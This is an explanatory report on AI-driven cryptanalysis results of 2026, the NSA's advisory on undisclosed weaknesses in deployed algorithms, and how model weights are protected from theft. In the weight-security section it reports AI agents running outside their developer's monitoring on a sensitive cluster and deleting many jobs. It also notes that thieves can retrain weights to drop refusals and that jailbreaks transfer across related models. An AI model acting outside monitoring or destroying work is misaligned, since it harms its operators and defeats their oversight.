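The AES attack took longer to check than to discover. Two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct, because nobody can run it. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify, because running the code shows whether it recovers the key. Two further attacks, which Anthropic described as preliminary, can be checked the same way. One is on LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for low-power devices, and the other is on Serpent, an older cipher with many rounds.

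| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | Mythos Preview's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | About 2^105 chosen plaintexts | 200–800 times faster, still about 2^105 chosen plaintexts |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 plaintext pairs and 2^86 work | Under 2^30 plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | Over 2^70 plaintext pairs and 2^90 decryptions | Practical key recovery |

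The LEA result is the most striking of these because it turned a theoretical attack into one that a desktop computer can run, although the full cipher has eleven more rounds than the version attacked. The model also improved attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon, each by less than a factor of ten. Poseidon is popular with designers of zero-knowledge proofs and is far younger than SHA-256.

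Green expects symmetric ciphers to hold up better than public-key algorithms. Designers of symmetric ciphers can combine many messy operations that are quick to run and hard to untangle. A public-key algorithm needs a mathematical structure that is easy to reverse only with the owner's secret key, and only a handful of suitable structures are known. The published record fits this expectation so far. Of the four break cases, a weakening of symmetric ciphers or hash functions has the least support from AI research.

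To let others follow the trend, Anthropic worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of many ciphers that anyone can use to test a language model. The company says that only a year earlier models could not break even the most basic ciphers. The benchmark is limited as a warning system because outsiders can run it only on models they have access to, and the strongest results of 2026 came from models that the laboratories had not released.

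### Simon's claimed attack on lattices

Three days after the HAWK announcement, Daniel Simon, an Amazon cryptographer known for an early quantum algorithm, posted a draft with a much more alarming claim. It described a quantum algorithm that he said solved the dihedral coset problem in polynomial time, meaning that its running time would grow only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. Researchers had previously connected the dihedral coset problem to lattices, so a fast solution would have severely damaged confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

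*Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) records that by 9 August Daniel Apon, who directs cryptography at the defence company Anduril, was questioning some of the draft's intermediate steps. According to the security company Keyfactor, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved about two weeks after the draft appeared that its argument could not lead to an efficient solution. Simon posted a revised version in October, but the three have not withdrawn their refutation.

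An organisation that had dropped ML-KEM in the first week of August would have done so unnecessarily. The HAWK attack came with code that anyone could run, while Simon's draft offered only a written argument, and its author's reputation could not make up for the lack of a demonstration. When a new break makes headlines, an assessor should first ask whether there is a working demonstration or a computer-checked proof. If there is neither, waiting two weeks for specialists to read the paper is usually safer than changing algorithms in a hurry.

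### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* variables and a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The task is to decide whether the variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Trying all the choices takes 2^*n* steps.

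Faster methods existed, but in the worst case all of them still multiplied the work by some fixed factor for each extra variable. Under the hypothesis, this was unavoidable. Formally, no algorithm could solve every formula in 2^o(*n*) steps, where o(*n*) is a quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of *n* as *n* grows. Both companies' models found algorithms that solve every formula in 2^o(*n*) steps.

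Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. That is about a seventieth of the output used for the AES attack. Anthropic's researchers worked with the model on the presentation, and the proof has been checked step by step in the software Lean. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

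The new algorithms apply to all 3-SAT formulas, so they may seem to threaten every cipher. Anyone can write AES as a 3-SAT formula, with variables for the bits of the key and all the intermediate values. Solving the formula reveals the key, so an algorithm that solved all 3-SAT formulas quickly would break AES.

Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm is too slow to break AES-128. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reported that it overtakes brute force only on formulas with more than 10^10,000 variables, whereas the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) has since reduced that threshold, but even a much lower one would not be enough. An attacker can always try the 2^128 possible keys, and the formula that encodes the cipher has many more variables than the key has bits. If it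 had 10,000 variables, an algorithm that cut the work from 2^10,000 steps to 2^1,000 would still be far slower than trying every key.

The hypothesis also never implied that ciphers are secure. It was that some formulas are hard, whereas a cipher needs nearly all the formulas that come from randomly chosen keys to be hard. The refutation doesn't change any of the security levels that NIST lists.

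The damage is to theoretical results. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate that hundreds of results, if not thousands, relied on the hypothesis. Typically, such a result shows that if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can solve a certain problem faster than a stated limit. With the hypothesis false, the result no longer guarantees that limit, and in some cases the limit is wrong. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that now have faster algorithms, including finding the largest set of points in a network with no direct links between them. It also reports that the improvement does not obviously extend to problems whose solution must be connected.

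Much of this can probably be rebuilt. Brunner and colleagues point to an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they prove equivalent to saying that the exponent cannot fall as low as *n*^0.99, or *n* to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms don't lower the exponent that far, so this assumption remains plausible. It also supports the usual way of proving that problems are hard. An assessor who finds a security proof that assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis should treat it as void until someone has redone it from an assumption that hasn't been refuted.

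Recent attacks on structured lattices use OpenAI's refutation, according to a footnote in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's assessment of Anthropic's lattice work. The attacks run on ordinary computers and are "slightly subexponential", which describes how the required computation grows with problem size, not how much is needed at the sizes used in practice. They did not change the group's advice on the lattice standards. The footnote appeared only five weeks after the refutation, which is very little time for a result in pure theory to lead to attacks, even theoretical ones.

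### Anthropic's four lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, all from an internal research version of Claude. One contains the quantum attack on the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the results in the other three support the security of lattice cryptography (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, formed shortly before publication and gave the first outside assessment.

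In these lattices, the degree, *n*, is the size of each repeating block, and the rank, *k*, is the number of blocks. ML-KEM always uses a degree of 256, and its three versions, ML-KEM-512, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024, are named for the combined size of their two, three or four blocks. The new attack exploits the repeating pattern, which the most practical attacks until now had ignored, as Ryan explains.

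For a fixed rank, the attack takes about *n*^O(log *n*) operations, which is called quasi-polynomial growth. As a simplified comparison, with logarithms to base 2, *n*^(log *n*) grows from 2^64 to 2^100 as *n* goes from 256 to 1,024, while 2^*n* grows from 2^256 to 2^1,024. Enlarging the blocks would therefore add far less security against a quantum computer than designers of these schemes used to think.

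The new attack needs far more operations than the simplified formula suggests, because the exponent also grows with the rank. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, it needs more than 2^1000 operations, a number the review group calls "galactic". Earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are still far out of reach, so the papers have not changed the practical strength of the standards today.

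The attack's effect on their future is harder to judge. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote before the release that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", though he saw no imminent danger. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a qualification he added after reading the paper, that the computation required is exponential in a power of the rank, and that the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that. The follow-up paper to watch for is therefore one that weakens the dependence on rank.

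Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic has become somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run but still counts them among "the strongest public key algorithms available". That seems a fair reading, because before November there was only a general suspicion that the repeating pattern might help an attacker, and now a proved algorithm uses it.

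Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Its other papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group takes this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices will withstand quantum computers. They are less efficient to use because their keys are larger. Aaronson recalls asking in 2022, when NIST chose the structured versions, why people did not accept the larger keys, and never getting an answer that fully satisfied him. NIST has also picked HQC, which rests on different mathematics, as a backup to ML-KEM.

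The review group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms. Breaking RSA-2048 with Shor's algorithm takes about 2^33 of the most resource-intensive quantum operations, while the new attack on ML-KEM takes more than 2^1000. A developer who stayed with RSA out of worry about lattices would therefore have much weaker protection against a quantum computer. The group also advises using the highest security level that an application can support, because ML-KEM's higher levels have a higher rank, which makes the new attack harder. Ryan says the strength of FN-DSA, a third lattice signature scheme still going through NIST's process, also needs reassessment, and expects this to take weeks or months. According to Anthropic, the weaknesses that it and OpenAI have kept unpublished are unrelated to these papers.

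The title of the attack paper leaked before publication. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had been briefed on the work, posted a hash of the title so he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. The hash function worked as designed, but a hash conceals a text only if nobody can guess the text, and language models are very good at guessing. A developer who publishes the hash of a short test result or a one-line policy, intending to reveal the text later, may be revealing it immediately.

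### Whether the timing is fortunate

Green argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for machines to become good at cryptanalysis, because the world is already replacing its public-key algorithms and it is better to learn of a weakness while the choice is still open. The exception, he said, would be if AI undermined all of the available hard problems, leaving nothing to move to.

HAWK is a good example in his favour. If NIST had standardised it and the attack had come five years later, every product that used it would have needed new keys or a new algorithm. Instead, a team withdrew the proposal without users noticing.

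The November attack fits the argument less well because many users have already made their choice. Martin reports that about 70% of browser traffic to Cloudflare now has ML-KEM protection, usually combined with an older algorithm. Browsers can switch again if necessary, but the encryption on traffic already recorded can't be changed, and neither can a signature scheme built into a chip. For hardware shipping in 2026 that must last ten years, the analysis is arriving as manufacturers make their final decisions or just after.

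Green's argument also holds only if defenders hear about the attacks. Anthropic warned HAWK's designers weeks in advance, but nothing obliges the next discoverer to do the same, and $100,000 is a small sum for an intelligence service. Laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research, as Anthropic and OpenAI say in their joint statement. Defenders need to be confident that an attack is real before they replace an algorithm, and checking the AES result took a month. An attacker with a practical attack can check it simply by trying it on a target.

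The published record also leaves out most failed attacks, so outsiders can't tell how much an algorithm has withstood. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has asked the laboratories to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort each one received. Until they do, the safest choices for a new safety measure are the symmetric algorithms that people have attacked longest, such as AES-256, and public-key algorithms that the owner can replace. Anthropic suspects that many less-studied ciphers in modern systems have weaknesses that models will soon be able to find, so there should be a specific reason for any measure to depend on an unusual cipher or a new hash function.

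## The undisclosed weaknesses announced in December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, US agencies and then two AI companies announced that AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. They did not say which algorithms are weak, and they published nothing that outsiders can check, whereas anyone could run the code that broke HAWK. Assessors have only a few short statements and experts' attempts to infer what those statements leave out.

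### The statements

On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems, the US government's classified and military networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's term for AI.) The agency called these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, "a significant threat".

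The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said more calmly in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two announcements. But they are compatible, because the NSA was warning organisations that must keep secrets for decades and counted quantum computers as part of the threat. The joint statement excludes only a threat that is both immediate and widespread.

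Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's guidance that day without adding technical detail. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant anything beyond the lattice papers Anthropic had published two days earlier, and the NSA had not said (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*). UK cybersecurity officials then confirmed that there was a previously undisclosed discovery, according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). They too saw "no immediate threat", and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre referred organisations to its 2025 migration timetable.

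On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement appears to refer to the lattice papers, not the private disclosures. The first assurance about the undisclosed findings came on 5 December, in the joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI.

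### What is confirmed and what is not

The two companies confirmed that the government's announcement of 2 December referred to weaknesses they had found separately while testing unreleased models. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They also said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Both have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

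These assurances suggest that the weaknesses are in the older public-key methods (RSA, traditional Diffie-Hellman key exchange and elliptic curves). NIST's post-quantum standards include the hash-based SLH-DSA, so the findings presumably don't break hash functions, at least in the way SLH-DSA uses them. A weakness in AES is also unlikely, because moving to post-quantum cryptography replaces public-key algorithms and would not fix a symmetric cipher.

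Nobody with direct knowledge has publicly said which of these is weak, how much security it has lost, what resources an attack would require or whether it would need a quantum computer. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the agencies and companies have not said whether the findings weaken the mathematical assumptions or defeat them completely. It is also unclear whether both companies found the same weakness.

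### The advisory's list of algorithms

The main technical clues are in an advisory that the NSA published with its press release. In it, the agency asks operators to record which algorithms each system uses and to look especially for any that are missing from its two approved lists, CNSA 1.0 and CNSA 2.0. The first list covers older algorithms and the second their post-quantum successors. As examples of what to look for, the agency names:

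- DSA, an old signature scheme
- every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, when used for key exchange or ECDSA signatures
- EdDSA, the family of signature schemes that includes Ed25519
- outdated settings for Diffie-Hellman key exchange
- pairing-based cryptography, which uses special elliptic curves to build more elaborate protocols

Valsorda reads this as a warning about 256-bit curves. P-256 is not among the exceptions, the mention of EdDSA suggests Ed25519, and most pairing-based systems also use groups of about 256 bits. DSA and the outdated Diffie-Hellman settings have almost disappeared from the internet anyway. RSA is not on the list, and elsewhere in the advisory the agency accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for root keys. Valsorda considers these stopgaps for systems that cannot yet use ML-DSA.

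In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) trusts Valsorda's judgement but infers less from the list. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would expect the same choices with or without a new attack. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) similarly note that the NSA has not approved any of the listed algorithms for national security systems and does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them.

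The breadth of the list supports Hurst, because it covers every curve but two, including some much larger than 256 bits. Valsorda describes Ed25519 as the only EdDSA scheme in NIST's specifications, but NIST's 2023 signature standard also includes Ed448, which uses a 448-bit curve. Ed448 belongs on a list of everything the NSA has not approved, but a warning about 256-bit curves would have no reason to include it.

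The NSA's treatment of RSA supports Valsorda. RSA with 2,048-bit keys also falls short of the earlier guidance, and NIST rates it weaker than P-256. Yet the NSA left it out of the examples and added a footnote saying that some older systems may still need it. On listed strength alone, P-256 had a stronger case for that exception. Hurst's explanation does not account for this difference, but the difference is only a hint, since the NSA may know that a lot of old equipment supports nothing better than RSA-2048.

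Valsorda finds another clue in the advice on hybrid key exchange, which combines ML-KEM with an older method. The NSA used to recommend against hybrids and now tells operators who need one how to configure it. He thinks the agency is in such a hurry that it will accept whatever is most widely available, which is a combination of ML-KEM-768 and X25519. Accepting this hybrid doesn't imply that the NSA trusts X25519, because an attacker would have to break both methods.

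Hurst instead attributes the hurry to AI getting better at mathematics and to the government knowing how slowly it changes its own systems. US agencies had until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, which uses signatures to protect the internet's address system, and NIST can still find federal domains without it. Hurst wrote this before the companies confirmed that the warning referred to real weaknesses unrelated to the lattice papers. His explanation now looks incomplete, but his argument about the list still holds.

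The NSA has also changed its advice before without any public sign of a new attack. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, recalls in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that in 2005 the agency urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later, it advised anyone who had not yet switched to save their money for post-quantum algorithms, because it had begun to worry about quantum computers.

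### Whether the attack needs a quantum computer

Valsorda argues that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a large advance in quantum hardware, and the agencies mention none. This argument is weaker than it looks. Google's estimate in March was also only a calculation, yet companies brought their migration dates forward partly because of it.

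The list is better evidence that the attack runs on ordinary computers, if the distinction between curves means anything. Shor's algorithm would break P-384 almost as easily as P-256, so a quantum attack would give little reason to abandon only P-256. An attack run on ordinary computers could easily be practical against P-256 but infeasible against P-384. But if the NSA was only repeating its old preferences, as Hurst suspects, the list is not evidence about the machine.

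### What the commentators add

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, is the only prominent commentator who has said he was briefed. "Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote on 2 December, and he advised: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." The second sentence is incomplete. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, completed it with "could be at risk", and Soghoian understood it the same way.

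Prince's briefing is a good reason to take the matter seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether RSA is affected. An executive who knew that only one family of algorithms was weak, and was not allowed to say which, might give the same advice. He would also have little reason to leave RSA out, since quantum computers will eventually force its replacement anyway.

Schneier first inferred from the advisory that somebody had significantly weakened elliptic curves, though almost certainly not enough to expose systems in operation. He later said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken and that other things were safe for now, but he did not know the details. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can carry out the attack in practice. Bellovin concluded that some curves are no longer strong enough and that AI has apparently made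 no progress on factoring, the problem behind RSA.

| Commentator | 256-bit curves | RSA | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valsorda | Likely broken or much weaker | Might be fine as a stopgap | Wording of the advisory |
| Hurst | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Comparison with earlier NSA guidance |
| Prince | Assume affected | Assume affected | Private briefing |
| Schneier | P-256 "broken" in the cryptographers' sense | Safe for now | Advisory and an unnamed source |
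| Bellovin | Some no longer strong enough | Still acceptable | Mostly Valsorda's analysis |

Three of the five suspect that the weaknesses affect elliptic curves in particular, but their opinions are not independent. Bellovin relies on Valsorda's analysis, and Schneier quotes it at length. What Schneier's source says would be valuable evidence if that person had seen the findings, but almost worthless if they were repeating the same inference. According to Soghoian, Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. He describes the migration as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

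A weakness in 256-bit curves is therefore the best-supported interpretation, though far from certain. For an assessor, wrongly trusting P-256 and Curve25519 is the worse mistake, because it could expose a secret permanently, while wrongly treating them as unsafe would bring forward a replacement that quantum computers make necessary anyway. It is reasonable to assume that a well-funded attacker can already break them, or soon will.

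Prince's broader warning matters most for systems that cannot yet use post-quantum signatures, because RSA-3072 and P-384 are the obvious stopgaps. Anyone who wants to take his advice literally can use the quantum-computer case as the test, except that the failure might come now instead of in the 2030s.

Hurst and Valsorda read the list differently but agree on the next steps. Both would move key exchange to hybrids with ML-KEM first, because recorded traffic is already at risk, and both want signatures to move sooner than planned. Hurst explains that adding a new root key is not enough, because a forger can still deceive every device that accepts the old one.

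### The dispute over secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Publishing a usable attack before people have replaced the affected algorithms would take that time away.

Disclosing even the name of the algorithm could help an attacker. The AES attack came only after a researcher had pushed the model to keep trying, and knowing that a weakness exists gives an attacker a similar reason to keep looking. But if Valsorda has read the advisory correctly, the NSA has already pointed attackers towards 256-bit curves, so continuing to withhold the name protects very little.

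The silence also causes problems. Johnson describes an "information vacuum" in which people speculated that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. Soghoian fears that a rushed replacement, on the scale of the Y2K repairs but without the years of planning and testing, could take down important systems. Organisations that cannot move directly to ML-DSA must choose between RSA and P-384 without knowing whether either is affected.

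Outsiders also cannot judge the reassurances. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts believed there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is true of the public record, but the people who hold the evidence have decided not to publish it. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who have seen it are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke.

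The discoverers could let outsiders check a result without revealing the method by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did in March. If an attack takes little enough computation, they could also recover a private key that independent cryptographers had generated as a test. Either demonstration would reveal which algorithm is weak, so it would make sense only after the companies and the government had decided to name the algorithm.

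Soghoian also objects to the NSA's role. The agency protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so a weakness that endangers American systems may also help it spy. He asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. The US government has a procedure for weighing these interests, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but he considers it biased. He would prefer officials to brief cryptographers who are free to speak, with NIST representing the government in public.

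*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA is considering rules that would require AI researchers to have security clearances for code-breaking work and give the agency a first look at their findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the rules could limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses using AI.

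Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly paused their cryptography research. Drawing on the same Reuters report, Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, writes that they did so at the NSA's request and that Anthropic's pause began in October. If so, the agency was worried at least a month before it warned the public. Soghoian calls the pause a shutdown that the NSA imposed.

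A long pause in testing would undermine the companies' case for secrecy. They say they test models before release to learn what the models can do and to warn defenders early. Without such tests, a company could release a model that finds attacks on widely used algorithms and learn of it only from users. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with such attacks, but they would struggle to check those safeguards without attempting the attacks themselves.

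Foreign laboratories would not have to stop this research. OpenAI has told its researchers to avoid it, but Schneier expects that to help for only "a few months", until open-source models catch up. A few months might cover much of the two companies' own migration, which they plan to finish in the first half of 2027, but the UK's timetable allows until 2031 for even the most important work. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts said controls on the research would harm national security.

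Withholding a working method for a few months is easier to justify than withholding the names of the weak algorithms. Defenders can replace an algorithm without knowing how the attack works, but they need to know which one to replace first. NIST is reviewing its older public-key standards and plans to publish a schedule for retiring them earlier, which may soon give defenders part of the answer. If it retires P-256 before the nominally weaker RSA-2048, Valsorda's reading will become much more likely.

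## Protecting model weights from theft

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers, close abusive users' accounts and withdraw the model altogether. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these safeguards and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Sometimes a restricted model and a public one differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only to invited organisations and Claude Fable 5 to everyone, but the two have identical weights, and Fable 5 runs behind more filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company document of that name. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

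Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that developers make a strong case that neither the use of their products nor the theft of their weights will make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Theft of weights is permanent because a company can't recall a copied file. The thief needs a cluster of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to use a file of several terabytes, but anyone with enough money can rent such a cluster.

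### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight security usually refer to the five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research institute RAND. Each level describes the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers a system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
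| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company run by one of the report's co-authors. Encryption can therefore be only part of a defence. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to write detailed requirements for the highest security level, assumes attackers with expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art". A system built to stop them can't rely on the listed strength of P-256, or of any other single algorithm, because the listing reflects only published attacks.

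### What Anthropic and OpenAI commit to

Neither company promises to keep out a determined state. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company first applied ASL-3, a standard from its safety policy, to its model Claude Opus 4. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that ASL-3 should stop most non-state attackers. The company excludes from this claim state programmes that specifically target it, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders". That last group is large, since it includes anyone with lasting access to systems that process weights and anyone who can request temporary access. ASL-3 is somewhat weaker than RAND's similarly named SL3, which covers insiders.

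Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's earlier policy included a promise to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic's announcement of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. Some of RAND's authors have since written an essay for the think tank IFP proposing a national effort to reach SL5.

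In its October 2026 safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, but considers it plausible that its models could automate top-level research as soon as early 2027. It may therefore need SL4 before it has finished those improvements.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a little more specific about cryptography. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and requires multi-factor login and approval by more than one person. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" but did not explain what had changed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is also rewriting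 the framework that links such abilities to safeguards.

These documents don't name any algorithms. Anthropic's list of ten notable controls doesn't mention encrypting the weights, though the company very probably encrypts them. An assessor who wants to apply the four break cases to either company will have to ask it directly.

### Where cryptography protects the file

The storage system encrypts the model's weight file on disk with AES, normally under a random key made for that file. A master key encrypts the file's key and stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them. To open the file, a server sends a request to decrypt the file's key. The key-management software checks that the requester has permission before the module decrypts the key.

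If the master key is also an AES key, the encryption uses no public-key mathematics, so neither a quantum computer nor an attack on elliptic curves would open a stolen disk. Some systems instead encrypt the file's key with an RSA or elliptic-curve public key, which is convenient for backups and for sharing files with partners. The file is then only as secure as that public key. Encryption in the data centre also doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

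When the weights file moves to another data centre over a connection that uses only X25519 for key exchange, the secrecy of the transfer depends on one 256-bit curve. A hybrid with ML-KEM removes that dependence. Another option is to encrypt the file before it leaves and send its key separately, for example under a symmetric key that the security modules at both sites already share. An eavesdropper who broke the connection would then get only a file still encrypted with AES. This does not help if the file's key later crosses the network under the same vulnerable key exchange.

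Ordinary accelerators can compute only with decrypted weights, so a server decrypts the weights and copies them into the accelerators' memory, where they remain readable as long as the model is in service. Anyone who takes control of one of these machines can copy the weights without breaking any cryptography. Secure enclaves, which a later section covers, are meant to prevent this.

Anthropic's staff log in with hardware security keys, small devices that each hold a private key. The login server sends a random challenge, the device signs it, and the server checks the signature against a stored public key. The signature also covers the site's address, so an attacker can't use a signature collected by a fake login page. Most of these devices sign with ECDSA on P-256. An attacker who obtained the public key and could calculate the private key from it could log in without the device, but login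 servers do not normally publish public keys.

Other protections need no cryptography. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive networks, prevents anyone from writing weights to outside storage, separates its networks from each other and monitors them centrally. The speed limit works because the files are so large. At 10 gigabits per second, a 2-terabyte file would be gone in under half an hour. At 10 megabits per second it would take more than 18 days, and somebody might notice. (These speeds are only illustrative, as Anthropic doesn't publish its limit.)

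Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. This control depends on cryptography because the system identifies the approver through a login. An attacker who could forge login signatures could impersonate both the requester and the approver.

Monitoring can detect misuse only on the systems it covers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes AI agents that ran outside the company's monitoring, on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone.

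### A worked example: a weight file recorded in 2026

If a developer sends a 2-terabyte weight file between data centres in December 2026 using X25519 alone, an intelligence service could record the encrypted traffic and store it on one ordinary disk. The limits on outgoing data wouldn't prevent this, because the developer is sending the file deliberately. The approval rule wouldn't prevent it either, because the eavesdropper never asks for access.

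How much this matters depends on whether the key exchange fails while the weights are still important. If they matter for two years, the attacker has until the end of 2028, and none of the forecasts discussed earlier predicts a large quantum computer by then. If they matter for nine years, until the end of 2035, the attacker's chance is about one in six under the combined forecast in *Quantum Horizon*. The specialists surveyed in 2024 were more pessimistic, at 34% by 2034. If the weights matter until 2040, the *Quantum Horizon* figure rises to nearly 30%.

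The machine's speed matters too, because large transfers often run over several connections at once, each with its own key. If a transfer used 64 connections, an atom-based machine that took 10 days per key would need about 21 months to recover the whole file, while Google's faster design would need about a day.

An attack that runs on ordinary computers could come much sooner. If the weaknesses announced in December affect Curve25519 and the attack is affordable, an intelligence service might be able to decrypt the recording within months, while the model is still among the best in the world.

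### How fast old weights lose importance

A stolen model is a fixed copy that falls behind as newer models improve. The security blogger considers the freely available GLM 5.3 to be as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, a thief who obtained the Mythos weights would gain little that wasn't already free, though the blogger offers no test results. In its June 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) also expects that training a dangerous model may come to need less computation, which would let more groups build their own. The thief would also not learn how to build a successor because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, that knowledge is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's expertise.

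A model's dangerous abilities don't disappear when a better model comes out. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2036, unless defences such as vaccines and the screening of DNA orders have improved. Old weights may also help someone attack newer models from the same developer, because a trick that gets past one model's refusals often works on related models.

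Anthropic's practice gives some support to this side, since in February 2026 it still required ASL-3 protection for some of its older models. But this is weak evidence about the long run, because the first model with ASL-3 protection had come out only nine months earlier.

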